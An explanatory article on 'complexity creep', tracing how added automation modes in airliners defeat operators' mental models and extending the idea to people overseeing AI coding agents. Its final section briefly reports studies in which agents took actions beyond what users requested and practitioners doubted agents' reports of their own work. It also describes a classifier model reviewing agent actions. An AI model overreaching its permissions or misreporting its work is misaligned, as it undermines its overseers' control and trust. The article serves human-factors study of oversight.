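# Complexity creep in automation and operators' understanding

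## What is complexity creep, and how does it defeat an operator's understanding?

Complexity creep is the accumulation of features and modes in a system until the people who run it can no longer form an accurate picture of how it works. The name comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people keep track of what complex machines are doing, and a former chief scientist of the US Air Force. She explained the idea to the offshore oil and gas industry with a shopping example. A company picks the system with 15 features over the one with 12 "because 15 must be better than 12", and repeats this reasoning with each purchase until it owns "all this stuff but we don't know how to work any of it". The talk was reported in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT's *Complexity Decreases Situation Awareness, Increases Human Error*. The workshop took place in Houston on 14 June 2017, according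 to its flyer, OESI and HFES's *Human Factors to Support Safer & Effective Offshore Energy Operations* (2017).

In that talk, Endsley used the term for both a habit and its result. Companies adopt complex systems for the sake of having them, without working out what they will gain. Their workers then struggle to understand the equipment well, use only a small part of it, and often misinterpret what it is doing.

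The term predates the talk and comes from a handbook for interface designers that Endsley wrote with Betty Bolté and Debra Jones in 2003. A second edition followed in 2012. The third edition, *Designing for Situation Awareness* (Endsley and Jones, 2025), keeps the chapter on complexity and extends the one on automation to cover AI.

### Situation awareness, mental models and modes

Endsley's wider subject is situation awareness (SA), which she divides into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what matters, Level 2 is understanding what it means, and Level 3 is projecting what will happen next. A pilot descending towards a runway reads the altitude and rate of descent (Level 1), realises that the aircraft is below its intended path (Level 2), and predicts that it will hit the ground short of the runway (Level 3).

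The step from Level 1 to the other two depends on a mental model, the operator's working understanding of how a system behaves. "Operator" here means the person who runs or supervises an automated system and has to step in when it goes wrong. *How User-Centered Design Supports Situation Awareness for Complex Interfaces* (Oury and Ritter, 2021) points out that a mental model is held in memory, so people can learn it and partly forget it, and that it may not match the designer's. In the diagram Endsley showed to a defence audience in *The Role of Situation Awareness and Cognitive Engineering in Future Weapon Requirements*, the mental model directs attention as well as supplying comprehension and projection.

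Modes make these models harder to build. A mode is a setting with its own set of rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. On the Airbus A320 airliner, for example, pilots set the descent with one knob, and a push-button determines whether the number is an angle or a vertical speed. The digits 33 can mean a slope of 3.3 degrees or a drop of 3,300 feet a minute, which at approach speed is roughly four times as steep. In January 1992, an A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into high ground near Mont Sainte-Odile. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, the pilots had selected the wrong units, and the unit appeared on the selection button but not on the display. French investigators considered a mix-up of this kind a likely explanation but could not prove it.

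### The eight demons

The handbook's name for the common causes of lost situation awareness is "SA demons", and there are eight:

- attentional tunnelling (fixing on one set of information and dropping the rest)
- the requisite memory trap (leaning on an overworked short-term memory)
- workload, anxiety, fatigue and other stressors
- data overload
- misplaced salience (bright or noisy signals that pull attention to the wrong thing)
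- complexity creep
- errant mental models
- out-of-the-loop syndrome

In section 3.6 of the second edition, Endsley and Jones trace complexity creep to the number of features in a system and the branching rules behind its behaviour. Complexity can slow perception, but they say it mainly impairs comprehension and projection (Levels 2 and 3 of situation awareness), so the operator sees the reading but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

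Jones and Endsley classified situation awareness errors in aviation in 1996, and Oury and Ritter report that about 20% occurred at the comprehension stage and about 3% at the projection stage. Most of the errors were therefore failures to perceive something in the first place, and complexity creep would have only a minor share if it affected only the later stages. But it may also cause some failures of perception. The largest single cause in Endsley's breakdown, at about 30% of all situation awareness errors, was failing to monitor or observe available information. If mental models direct attention, a poor model will produce some of those failures because the operator does not know where to look, though these figures cannot show how many.

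### How it differs from neighbouring problems

The A320's descent control helps distinguish complexity creep from the problems that people confuse with it. Its push-button switches the vertical setting between speed and angle, and the horizontal setting between heading (where the nose points) and track (the path over the ground). A pilot who presses it to change the horizontal setting therefore also changes what the descent number means. If the pilot never learned this link, or has forgotten it, because the cockpit contains so many like it, then complexity creep has left a gap in the pilot's mental model.

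An operator can have an errant mental model without lacking any knowledge. The pilot knows the rules of both modes but believes that the panel is in the angle mode when it is in the speed mode, and so reads the display by the wrong rules. Endsley's taxonomy of SA errors, which appears in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, has separate entries under comprehension for a missing or incomplete mental model and for the use of an incorrect one. It also lists the incomplete model under projection, which fits the claim that complexity harms both levels.

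In data overload, radio calls, alarms and changing numbers arrive faster than the pilot can take them in, so the pilot doesn't read the descent rate, although they would have understood it at a glance. In out-of-the-loop syndrome, the pilot has spent an hour watching the autopilot instead of flying, and is therefore slow to notice the steep descent and to regain enough understanding to take over. According to JPT, Endsley told her Houston audience that people lose vigilance after about 20 to 30 minutes of monitoring, and that even those who monitor actively understand less than they would if they were doing the task by hand.

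Ordinary feature creep is a problem for the manufacturer because engineers keep adding functions to the panel and the project runs late and over budget. Users may still understand every function of the finished product. Complexity creep can occur even when a product arrives on time and under budget.

Actual accidents are hard to assign to a single demon. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* presents the Mont Sainte-Odile crash as an out-of-the-loop case because the crew did not make the usual checks. If the crew held a false belief about which mode was active, the crash would be a case of an errant mental model, and a critic of the panel could just as fairly blame the double-acting button. Endsley herself described out-of-the-loop syndrome as directly related to complexity. The demons are best read as contributing causes, several of which can operate in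 one accident, and any tally of accidents by demon would depend heavily on who classified them.

### From added features to a failed prediction

A long list of features can lead to wrong predictions because each new feature brings its own rules, and often an exception to a rule that operators already know. On an autopilot with only a vertical speed setting, "the number is a rate of descent" is a complete rule. Once the angle mode is added, that rule holds only some of the time, so the operator must also check which mode is active.

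Workers practice some of these rules more than others. Most working days require the same few functions, so workers end up using small subsets of their systems. They get almost no practice with a branch that comes up once a year, and people tend to forget what they do not practice.

So operators reasonably keep a simplified model, which is easy to hold in mind and gives the right answer nearly every day. But as long as the system stays on familiar branches, an operator with this partial model makes the same predictions as one with the full model, so neither gets any signal that one of them is missing something.

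Then an unusual combination of circumstances triggers a rarely used branch of the system's logic. The operator may read the display correctly but interpret it through the simplified model, and so expect something that will not happen. The operator's next action can be entirely reasonable for the situation they think they are in. Endsley made this point in Houston about human error in general, saying that people often make the right decision based on a wrong picture of what is happening.

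This mechanism implies that when equipment has become more complex than its operators' mental models of it, they should work competently for long stretches and be surprised mainly in infrequent modes and combinations. A good routine record is therefore weak evidence that operators understand the system. Equipment that is merely awkward, by contrast, trips people up every day, and they complain about it or learn their way round it.

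### System, operational and apparent complexity

A complicated machine can be simple to use, so in chapter 8 of the handbook, Endsley and Jones distinguish three kinds of complexity. System complexity is how many parts and functions the machine has and how much they depend on one another. Operational complexity is the part of this that affects what a given operator has to do. Apparent complexity is the complexity that operator encounters when using the machine.

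An automatic gearbox shows why it matters to distinguish system complexity from operational complexity. It contains more machinery than a manual one, so its system complexity is higher, but the driver has one less pedal and fewer decisions to make. A mechanic repairing it has to deal with the extra machinery, so the same gearbox has low operational complexity for the driver and high operational complexity for the mechanic.

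Apparent complexity has three components. Cognitive complexity is how difficult the logic is that an operator must keep in mind to explain and predict what the system does. Display complexity depends on how much the screens and panels show and how they arrange it. Task complexity is the number and intricacy of the steps needed to complete a task.

A designer can lower one kind of complexity while raising another. The A320's descent control keeps display complexity low by giving one number two meanings, which saves knobs and windows but raises cognitive complexity. A panel with fewer controls can therefore be harder to understand. Complexity creep in Endsley's sense is mainly growth in cognitive complexity, and a count of features is only a rough guide to it because it measures the machine, not the operator's difficulty in understanding it.

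### What three extra features can add

A hypothetical example shows how rough this is. Suppose each feature can be either on or off. A system with n features then has 2ⁿ possible configurations and n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. With 12 features, there are 4,096 configurations and 66 pairs. With 15, there are 32,768 configurations and 105 pairs. Endsley's buyer has lengthened the feature list by a quarter, but has multiplied the configurations by eight and added 39 pairs in which one feature might interfere with another.

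Both figures are upper bounds, usually far above what an operator has to deal with. Safety interlocks rule out many configurations, and others never arise in service or differ in ways that don't affect the job. Most pairs of features in a sensible design don't interact.

Whether the features are independent matters more than any of this. If each of the 15 features does the same thing whatever the other 14 are doing, 15 rules cover all 32,768 configurations, and the operator can work out the system's behaviour one feature at a time. Three more independent features add only three more rules. But when one feature changes what another does, the operator needs an extra rule for that pair, and interactions among three or more features add further rules.

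An everyday example is the Mercedes-Benz feature that stored a driver's preferred seat position in the car key. Seat memory and keys are each easy to understand. But drivers who borrowed a spouse's key triggered the spouse's settings and could not get their own position back, according to CBS News' *Defeating Feature Fatigue*, a digest of a *Harvard Business Review* article. The company later removed more than 600 electronic functions from its cars.

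Marketing researchers similarly distinguish between the variety of a product's features and the connections among them. McCombs School of Business' *Marketers Can Manage ‘Feature Creep’* describes four experiments in which 1,300 people judged smart home systems and smartphones. A system that controls the floor heating, the refrigerator and the television has dissimilar features, while one that closes the blinds and starts the audio whenever the television comes on has interrelated features. The experiments examined buyers' expectations and did not test anyone's ability to run a system. Still, a designer worried about complexity creep should count the connections among features before counting the features themselves.

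### Why features accumulate

Programmers called the underlying tendency "creeping featurism". The Jargon File's entry on the term, part of a long-running glossary of hacker slang, attributes it to people who keep thinking that a system would be better with one more feature. Planning is a lot of work and one small addition is easy, so the system grows into a patchwork. Each addition helps somebody, but problems arise from the way the additions interact, and usually nobody is responsible for assessing their combined effect.

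Organisations do the same thing with whole systems. Endsley's slides for the defence audience describe data coming from many separate sources: "each new system is just added on", and the decision maker has to make sense of it all. She said in Houston that companies install components piecemeal on drilling sites and leave workers to figure out the intricacies.

Buyers also add pressure, and there is experimental evidence of this. In 2005 Debora Thompson, Rebecca Hamilton and Roland Rust, then at the University of Maryland, published three studies of "feature fatigue" to test whether people choose products by the same standards before and after using them. The participants were undergraduates, in groups of 130 to 190 according to CBS News, and the products were digital audio and video players.

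In the first study described in AcaWiki's research summary *Feature Fatigue*, participants judged players with different numbers of features and then said which they would choose. They expected players with more features to be more capable but harder to use, and they still favoured them. Two of the researchers recalled in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Which Features Increase Customer Retention?* that, in one comparison, a player with 21 features drew more initial interest than one with seven. The usability consultancy Human Factors International noted that novices expected more difficulty than experts did but still wanted all the features.

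In the second study, participants chose the features of their own player. Most chose many, even though they again expected this to make the player harder to use. The third study compared how people rated players with a low, medium or high number of features before and after using them. Capability mattered more to the ratings before use, and ease of use mattered more afterward. The university's announcement, Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006), reports that 66% preferred the model with the most features when they chose from features alone, while 56% preferred a simpler model once they had used one.

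In the researchers' mathematical model, the number of features that maximizes first purchases is higher than the number that maximizes earnings from a customer over time. A firm that designs for first purchases will therefore tend to include too many features.

These results are good evidence about how people choose products but weaker evidence about how well they understand them. The two percentages in the announcement come from different studies, so they don't show the same people changing their minds, and as many as 44% may still have wanted the fullest model after trying it. The studies measured preference and satisfaction, not whether anyone had formed an accurate mental model of a player. They do show that buyers can foresee that more features will make a product harder to use and still give this too little weight, which is the mistake in Endsley's story of the 15 features. An industrial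 buyer has even less reason to correct it, because the students had to use what they chose, whereas the manager who compares feature lists for a drilling rig will probably never operate the equipment.

An experiment in *Prior Valuation Bias* (2022) measured performance more directly. People played a computer game for money and could pay for extra controls. On average, they offered more than they could reasonably hope to earn back through higher scores. Those who bought the controls tried them briefly, stopped using them, and finished with lower payoffs than players who had declined the upgrade or had never been offered it. Because the buyers chose the upgrade themselves, some of the shortfall may reflect differences between the players rather than an effect of the controls. But the pattern matches Endsley's description of workers who fall back on using a small part of an expensive system.

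Operators of automated equipment often can't ignore confusing extra controls the way the game's players can, because some systems change modes on their own, and airliners have gained more modes over the generations.

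## What does the record of aircraft automation show?

In 1964, the Boeing 727's autopilot could hold an altitude or a heading and follow radio beams, but it could not control the throttles. Forty years later, a typical airliner had about 25 modes for controlling thrust, direction and height, according to a report by Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008).

In *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, the MIT engineers Vakil and Hansman (2000) used flight manuals and interviews with pilots to trace how aircraft automation grew more complex. They also devised a score for the complexity of a mode transition (a change from one mode to another) and checked it against the transitions that pilots find hard.

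### From the 727 to the 777

The table shows how the modes for height and speed changed over four generations of Boeing aircraft.

| Aircraft | Added | Dropped or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 727 (1964) | Altitude Hold, two modes for the glide slope (the radio beam that leads down to a runway), a pitch knob | (starting point) |
| 747 (1973) | Vertical Speed, two airspeed modes, Altitude Capture, Turbulence, a Performance Management System for cruise | Nothing |
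| 757 (1983) | Flight Level Change, three Vertical Navigation modes, modes for take-off, landing flare and go-around, two thrust modes, steering through the control wheel, protection against stalling and overspeed | Pitch knob, one airspeed mode, Turbulence, Performance Management System |
| 777 (1995) | Flight Path Angle, fly-by-wire controls | Almost nothing |

That makes four entries for the 727, ten for the 747 and 18 for the 757. More capable modes replaced most of those that were dropped. The 747's airspeed mode, for example, used the aircraft's pitch to hold a speed. Its replacement on the 757, Flight Level Change, does the same but also sets the throttles to idle or climb power, so pilots need to know more about it.

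Engineers add a mode when they need a behaviour that the existing modes can't produce. Boeing added Vertical Speed and Flight Path Angle, the two descent settings on the A320's knob, to its own aircraft one at a time for this reason. Vertical Speed works from air pressure and Flight Path Angle from the path relative to the ground, so the second needed its own mode.

Vakil and Hansman think the most significant change was probably in navigation. Early autopilots followed one radio beacon at a time, and the crew managed the route and tuned in each new beacon. Once the aircraft could work out its own position, engineers could make a mode change depend on reaching a particular place, altitude or speed. Pilots still command some mode changes directly with a button. They arm others in advance, and the system makes them when a further condition is met. The system also makes some changes without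 any request from the pilot, for example when the aircraft goes too fast.

The number of cockpit displays peaked in about the early 1970s and then fell, because a single screen could show many pages. Counting the hardware would therefore have missed much of the growth in complexity.

### No overall model to learn

Vakil and Hansman searched nine aircraft types for a consistent overall account of how the automation behaves, which pilots could learn and reason from. They found none, and the avionics manufacturers they contacted could not supply one. They argue that the original designs may have been straightforward but lost their consistency as later engineers added to them without knowing the reasoning behind them.

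Growing complexity is a plausible explanation, but the list also includes the 727. If that plane's autopilot, with four vertical modes, already lacked a consistent model, growth can't be the whole explanation. It may also be that nobody ever wrote a consistent model down.

Without such a model, pilots have to learn exceptions one by one. Pressing the Altitude Hold button levels off a Boeing 737 during an ordinary climb but does nothing once the aircraft is following the glide slope. More strangely, the effect of the knob that selects the level-off altitude can depend on how fast the pilot turns it. For example, a 737 might be descending through 31,000 feet in Vertical Speed mode with 29,000 feet selected when the pilot turns the knob up to 35,000. If the pilot turns it quickly, the aircraft keeps descending, with no selected altitude below it to stop at. If the pilot turns it very slowly,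 the aircraft levels off near 31,000 feet. If the pilot turns it at a speed in between, the aircraft starts to level off and then resumes its descent, less steeply than before.

The cause is a timer that delays the autopilot's response to a new altitude by two seconds. The training material did not mention the timer, and the researchers needed simulator tests to find out what it did.

Pilots and engineers can also understand the same system differently. In 1994, an Airbus A310 was approaching Orly airport in Paris. Following the guidelines, the crew had selected the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. When they lowered the flaps at too high a speed, the autopilot switched to a protective mode and pitched the aircraft up towards that altitude. Under the engineers' rule, the aircraft always flies towards the selected altitude, but pilots who later flew the scenario in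 an experiment expected it to keep descending at a slower rate.

### Scoring a transition

"Complex" could easily become just another word for "confusing to pilots". To avoid this, Vakil and Hansman borrowed a measure from software engineering called cyclomatic complexity, which counts the linearly independent paths through a program (roughly, the basic routes that combine to give all the others). For a mode transition, their formula is:

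v = C + B + t

C is the number of conditions that decide whether the transition happens. B is the number of extra branches created when either of two conditions is enough. The last term, t, is the number of possible end states, each consisting of a mode and its target, such as a particular altitude or rate of descent.

A simple case is the change from following a programmed route to flying a heading that the pilot selects. It depends on one switch and has one outcome, so v = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The two paths are a mode change if the pilot operates the switch and no change otherwise.

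The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 has a much more complicated mode transition. Its Altitude Capture mode levels the aircraft off smoothly at the selected altitude, but it can revert to Vertical Speed, and the aircraft then stops levelling off. Moving the wheel that sets the rate of climb or descent can cause this. The transition has seven conditions, one extra branch and two possible end states, so v = 7 + 1 + 2 = 10.

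The score is somewhat arbitrary. An extra condition adds one if it is joined by "and" but two if it is joined by "or", and a logician can often rewrite one as the other without changing anything about the aircraft. The score also depends on how much detail the analyst includes. Vakil and Hansman kept to the detail in the flight crew manuals because pilots build their mental models partly from these, but a score based on a manual misses anything the manual omits.

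### What 93 pilots found difficult

The researchers then surveyed 93 pilots online. Nearly all flew for airlines, and they averaged over 10,000 flight hours. Each could name up to three transitions that they found most complex, describe them and compare them with others. Most answers involved modes for height and speed, and the transitions most often led to Altitude Capture.

Only 29 of the transitions that pilots had named came from aircraft with good enough documentation to score, and these averaged 6.45. For comparison, the researchers scored 33 typical non-emergency transitions from the 737-300 and 757 manuals, and these averaged 3.91. The transitions named by pilots had more conditions on average (3.03 against 2.00), more branches (1.62 against 0.67) and slightly more end states.

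So a score worked out from manuals could distinguish, on average, the transitions that pilots complained about from ordinary ones. Pilots also rated most of the transitions they had named as more complicated than two reference transitions, which scored 2 and 5, and they saw a bigger difference from the simpler one. But among the named transitions, higher scores did not go with higher ratings of difficulty. Vakil and Hansman suggest that this is because they scored the manuals' version of each transition, and pilots' own versions may differ. The sample of 29 transitions may also have been too small to reveal a modest relationship.

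The survey has other weaknesses. Pilots who chose to answer may have had more trouble with automation than most, and they may have named the modes they used most often. They also had to estimate how many paths each transition had, which could have led them to name transitions with many paths. The two groups also do not match exactly, because the 29 included transitions from the A320 and the comparison group did not.

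To the researchers' surprise, respondents classed 57% of the difficult transitions as automatic but also 46% as manual (one transition could be both). Systems that change modes on their own are therefore only part of the problem, because pilots can also be unsure what will follow when they make the change themselves.

### What pilots said they understood, and what they did

Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, had already asked pilots directly how well they understood the automation. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports two surveys, a year apart, of crews flying the then-new Boeing 757 at two US airlines. The first received 166 replies and the second 133. In the second, over half agreed that the automation still surprised them at times, and some said there were modes and features they still didn't understand.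 Most were nonetheless enthusiastic about the aircraft.

A decade later, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward of the University of California, San Diego asked pilots of the 757 and the similar 767 at another airline many of the same questions for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*. The 562 respondents had trained on the aircraft an average of five years earlier. On a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement, they averaged 3.37 on still being surprised by the automation, but only 2.48 on there being modes they didn't understand. Both figures were lower among pilots with more hours on automated aircraft.

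Pilots can be surprised by modes they think they understand because they don't notice what their simplified mental models leave out. Vakil and Hansman reproduce a record of mode changes on ordinary 757 flights in which many permitted transitions seldom or never appeared. They also cite the researcher Denis Javaux, who argues that pilots gradually drop a condition from their mental model if it is nearly always satisfied. He calls this "frequential simplification".

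Some survey answers may repeat what pilots tell one another. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* describes a later project in which the San Diego group interviewed pilots who were about to learn the A320. These pilots raised the same worries whether or not they had ever flown an automated aircraft. Pride may also keep some pilots from admitting that they don't understand something. Fewer than one in five recipients returned the San Diego survey.

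Simulator studies avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can watch what pilots do. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) combined reports from airline operations with an experiment. The experiment tested how well pilots knew the flight management system, the computer that flies the programmed route, and how well they kept track of its modes. Hutchins and colleagues cite Sarter and Woods's work as observational and experimental evidence that pilots misunderstand autoflight modes.

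Five years later, in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) brought together what they had learned from simulators, surveys and incidents. Crews generally failed to spot their mistakes from the displays. They noticed when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they might have little time to recover.

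### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known recent failure of pilots' understanding involved a single function, MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at steep nose-up angles, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down to compensate. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to switch to the MAX with little extra training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from one sensor on each aircraft triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

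MCAS, like many of the modes in Vakil and Hansman's history, began as an addition to an existing design. But the case differs from complexity creep because the first of these crews had no information about the function, and removing other features would not have given them any. Information alone was not enough either, since Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the second crash. The case is closer to the 737's undocumented timer, though with far worse consequences, than to an autopilot that has accumulated too many modes.

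### Why did flying get safer?

Newer aircraft crash less often than older ones, though one might expect the opposite if growing complexity defeats pilots' understanding. Boeing's figures up to 1997, which Vakil and Hansman reproduce, show fewer aircraft lost per million departures in each successive generation. Investigators blamed the flight crew for about 70% of accidents with known causes, and this share stayed roughly constant, so accidents attributed to crews must have become rarer too. The decline continued, and Mohrmann (2026) reports in *Solving the brittleness problem* that accidents per million flights fell by 60% between 2001 and 2019.

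This is strong evidence against any claim that complex automation has made flying more dangerous overall, but weaker evidence about complexity creep. Newer aircraft also had better engines and warning systems, and the automation itself prevented some errors, so the figures can't show how a simpler autopilot with the same benefits would have performed. Accidents are also a poor guide to how often pilots are confused. Woods and Sarter found that most breakdowns between crews and automation had no serious consequences, largely because skilled people worked around them.

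Accident rates also tend to rise shortly after a new generation of aircraft arrives and then fall. The A320 had a poor early record, and Vakil and Hansman suggest that it improved as crews, procedures and training material adapted to the aircraft. So people can learn to operate a complicated system safely, but they learn about some of its hazards by encountering them in use. The San Diego survey suggests that some surprises continue even after years on the same aircraft.

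### Does complexity cause the confusion?

Industry professionals have long thought that complexity makes automation harder for pilots to understand. Hutchins and colleagues describe a major 1999 review by Ken Funk and others in which complexity and pilots' failures of understanding both ranked as major problems. But the review largely covered perceived problems. If people call a system complex because it confused someone, every confusing system will count as complex, and complexity cannot be used to predict confusion.

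An independent measure of complexity avoids circular reasoning because analysts can score a transition before any pilot has flown it, and the score can turn out to be wrong. Vakil and Hansman's measure was right about the two groups of transitions but didn't help rank the difficult ones. This result modestly supports the idea that complicated logic is hard to understand, but it is also a reason not to use the score to measure how hard the logic is.

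Even a better correlation would not rule out other causes. Altitude Capture has complicated logic, but it also reconfigures the aircraft very quickly, and pilots might struggle with it for that reason alone. Poor feedback is another possible cause. The Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World found that 30–40% of mode changes on the main flight display went unnoticed, even though a green box briefly appears around each one. Pilots who miss a change will be surprised by what follows, however simple the logic. Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the pilot's mental model has gaps, and feedback is weak. Complexity can widen those gaps, but the other two conditions can occur in a simple system.

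To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary the logic while holding the timing and displays constant. Vakil and Hansman describe a small step in this direction, a preliminary experiment in which people predicted the behaviour of a calculator with consistent rules more accurately than that of an ordinary, less consistent one. This suggests that inconsistent logic can itself cause wrong predictions, though using a calculator is very different from managing an airliner's descent.

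Mohrmann, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues that crews respond poorly to unclear situations partly because aircraft have become more complex, but also because years of reliable systems and strict procedures have eroded pilots' knowledge and flexibility. Commercial pressure on training makes this worse. He uses accidents chosen to illustrate the argument, so he has not measured how much each cause contributes. If he is right, operators' understanding of a system can decline even when the system doesn't change, and counting its modes or paths would not reveal the decline.

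## Does the problem carry over to people overseeing AI systems?

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation can make an operator's job harder, because the operator needs more skill to manage the automated system but gets less practice at the task itself. Endsley extended this argument to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She counts growing system complexity among the problems that carry over from older automation to AI, along with lost skills, heavier mental workload and poorer situation awareness. She doesn't use the phrase "complexity creep" in that paper, so applying the idea to AI is an inference from her work.

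Endsley adds five ironies that she thinks AI creates:

- AI is still not very intelligent.
- The more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less people can understand it.
- The more capable it is, the worse people are at compensating for its shortcomings.
- The more intelligent it is, the harder it is for people to find its limits and biases and decide when to use it.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how far to trust it.

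### Why learned behaviour is hard to model

The irony about understanding comes from how engineers build AI. Programmers write the rules of a conventional autopilot, so an engineer can in principle look them up, however complicated they have become. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, so it has no list of rules to read. Endsley notes that even its developers often don't know which features of a situation it responds to.

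Users therefore have to build their mental models from experience, and they often get them wrong. Endsley cites Druce and colleagues, who found that people readily adopt very inaccurate models of an AI system and then resist correction.

The system may also change after people have learned how it behaves. Endsley was thinking of AI that keeps learning as it encounters new situations, so its users may not notice what has changed or be trained on it. Most of today's language models don't learn continuously from use. Instead, their developers train and release a version, then later replace it. Developers can announce each change, but users still have to learn how the new version behaves.

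### Features, opacity and updates

Much of the current concern is about AI agents, which are AI models that can take actions such as editing files or sending messages. A person overseeing one may fail to understand it for three reasons.

One source of complexity in an AI system is the features around the model, including its tools, permission settings, memory of earlier conversations and any helper agents it can start. Growth in these features is complexity creep in the strict sense, because each one adds rules and exceptions for the operator to learn, as new cockpit modes did.

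The model itself is also opaque, and removing features would not change that. Even a model with no tools, no memory and only one mode would have no rules that people could read.

Updates are a separate problem because they can change behaviour that operators have already learned, even when they add no features. A simple system that changes every week could be harder to predict than a complicated one that stays the same for years.

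These difficulties are harder to separate in use than on paper. Suppose an agent doesn't run a command that it ran yesterday. A permission rule may have blocked the command, the model may have chosen another approach, or an update may have changed the rule or the model. The operator sees the same missing result in each case.

### The growth of one coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its permission modes determine what it can do without asking first. Anthropic's documentation listed four of these modes in September 2025 and six by June 2026. The main table of settings grew from 20 entries in October 2025 to 111 in June 2026.

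The second comparison exaggerates the growth. Some of the new entries had moved from another file, some are cosmetic, and others are for administrators. A separate table of permission settings grew only from six entries to seven.

As with the smart home systems and the A320's push-button, the connections between features matter more than the number of features. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in a version from November 2026, describes several such connections. In plan mode, the agent proposes changes without making them. Pressing Shift+Tab normally exits this mode, but if a finished plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan and the agent starts editing.

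Plan mode has also changed. In September 2025, the agent could analyse a project but could not run commands. By November 2026, it could run commands to explore the project, and whether it needed the user's approval depended on the availability of two other modes and on another setting. A user who learned the old rule now has an incorrect mental model of the mode, even though its name hasn't changed.

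The starting mode has changed too. In auto mode, a classifier (a second AI model), rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Developers had to switch this mode on at first, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the usual starting mode for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The former default, which asks the user about most actions, now appears on screen as "Manual" but is still called "default" in the settings files.

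Auto mode adds another feature and also makes the system more opaque. A pilot or engineer could in principle look up the conditions for a mode transition, but a user can't work out from a manual whether the classifier will block a particular action. Anthropic publishes the kinds of action it blocks, but the decision in each case depends on a model's judgement.

Updates arrive quickly. The highest version number in Anthropic's documentation rose by 120 in about five months, from 2.1.182 in June to 2.1.302 in late November. Most users won't need to know about most of these changes.

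All of this shows that the product has grown, but it can't show that anyone is confused. There are also good reasons for many of the exceptions. For example, a project's settings file can't turn on auto mode, so a project downloaded from a stranger can't give the agent more freedom. Auto mode also saves the user from answering repeated requests, so a typical working day may have become simpler even as the full set of rules has grown.

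### What users get wrong

Cars were an early test of modes in a product that relies on AI. For *Autonomous driving systems* (2017), Endsley drove a Tesla Model S for six months and recorded her experiences, including her own situation awareness. She reported mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes and difficulty developing a mental model. She was the only driver, and an expert who knew what to look for, so her study shows that these problems can occur but not how common they are.

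Some evidence suggests that other drivers had similar trouble. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with any version of its Autopilot driving system. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the remedy Tesla described would improve warnings to drivers and reduce mode confusion. But the recall also concerned drivers misusing the system and paying too little attention, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the modes.

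Memory is a good example of a feature added around a language model. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) had very different ideas of how it works. A substantial group thought a chatbot's memory lasts for only one conversation, and some users start a new chat to clear it. This works if nothing carries over between conversations, but it fails in some cases once developers add a lasting memory, just as the rule "the number is a rate of descent" fails once an autopilot has an angle mode.

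People can also misunderstand agents that have no complicated settings. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), researchers watched 31 people try commercial AI agents for the first time. The agents often didn't behave as users expected, and users misunderstood basic points such as when and why they had to take over. They built their mental models from the agents' results because the interfaces gave few clear cues in advance. The study can't show whether these misunderstandings last, since beginners might improve with practice.

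In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied people with more experience, interviewing 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveying 115. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of the agents' behaviour as partial or absent, but 73.0% of the survey respondents said they understood it fully. The results may differ because the two groups contained different people, or because an interviewer's questions can expose gaps that a tick-box does not. Salerno and colleagues also warn that people usually overrate their own understanding.

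In the same survey, 62.6% doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed. So at least 41 of the 115 respondents had these doubts while also claiming full understanding. The two answers are compatible, since someone can understand how an agent works and know that its reports are unreliable. But the overlap suggests that "full understanding" often meant less than being able to predict what the agent would do.

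The interviews contain signs of both complexity creep and opacity. One practitioner could understand only the agent's output and whatever else they could observe, which suggests opacity inside the model. Another complained about helper agents working in the background: "you can't really perceive that." The helpers are an added feature, and removing them would remove this difficulty.

Adding controls to an AI system doesn't necessarily help people oversee it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. The researchers found that policies users wrote in advance blocked less of this overreach than either approving actions one at a time or leaving the review to an AI model. Participants explicitly approved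 most of the overreaching actions. They may have misunderstood these actions, or been tired or inattentive, so the result is only indirect evidence about mental models.

### Error patterns and updates

Experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2019 were a cleaner test of what makes an AI system hard to predict. Online workers played factory-line inspectors and decided whether to rely on an AI's recommendations. They had to learn from experience when the AI made mistakes, and the researchers controlled the pattern of those mistakes.

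People and AI did better together when the AI's errors followed a simple rule, such as failing on one combination of an object's visible features. They did worse when the rule had more conditions or when the AI failed only some of the time in the same circumstances. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how useful an AI system is to the person overseeing it. If two systems make the same number of mistakes, the one whose mistakes are easier to describe will be easier to oversee.

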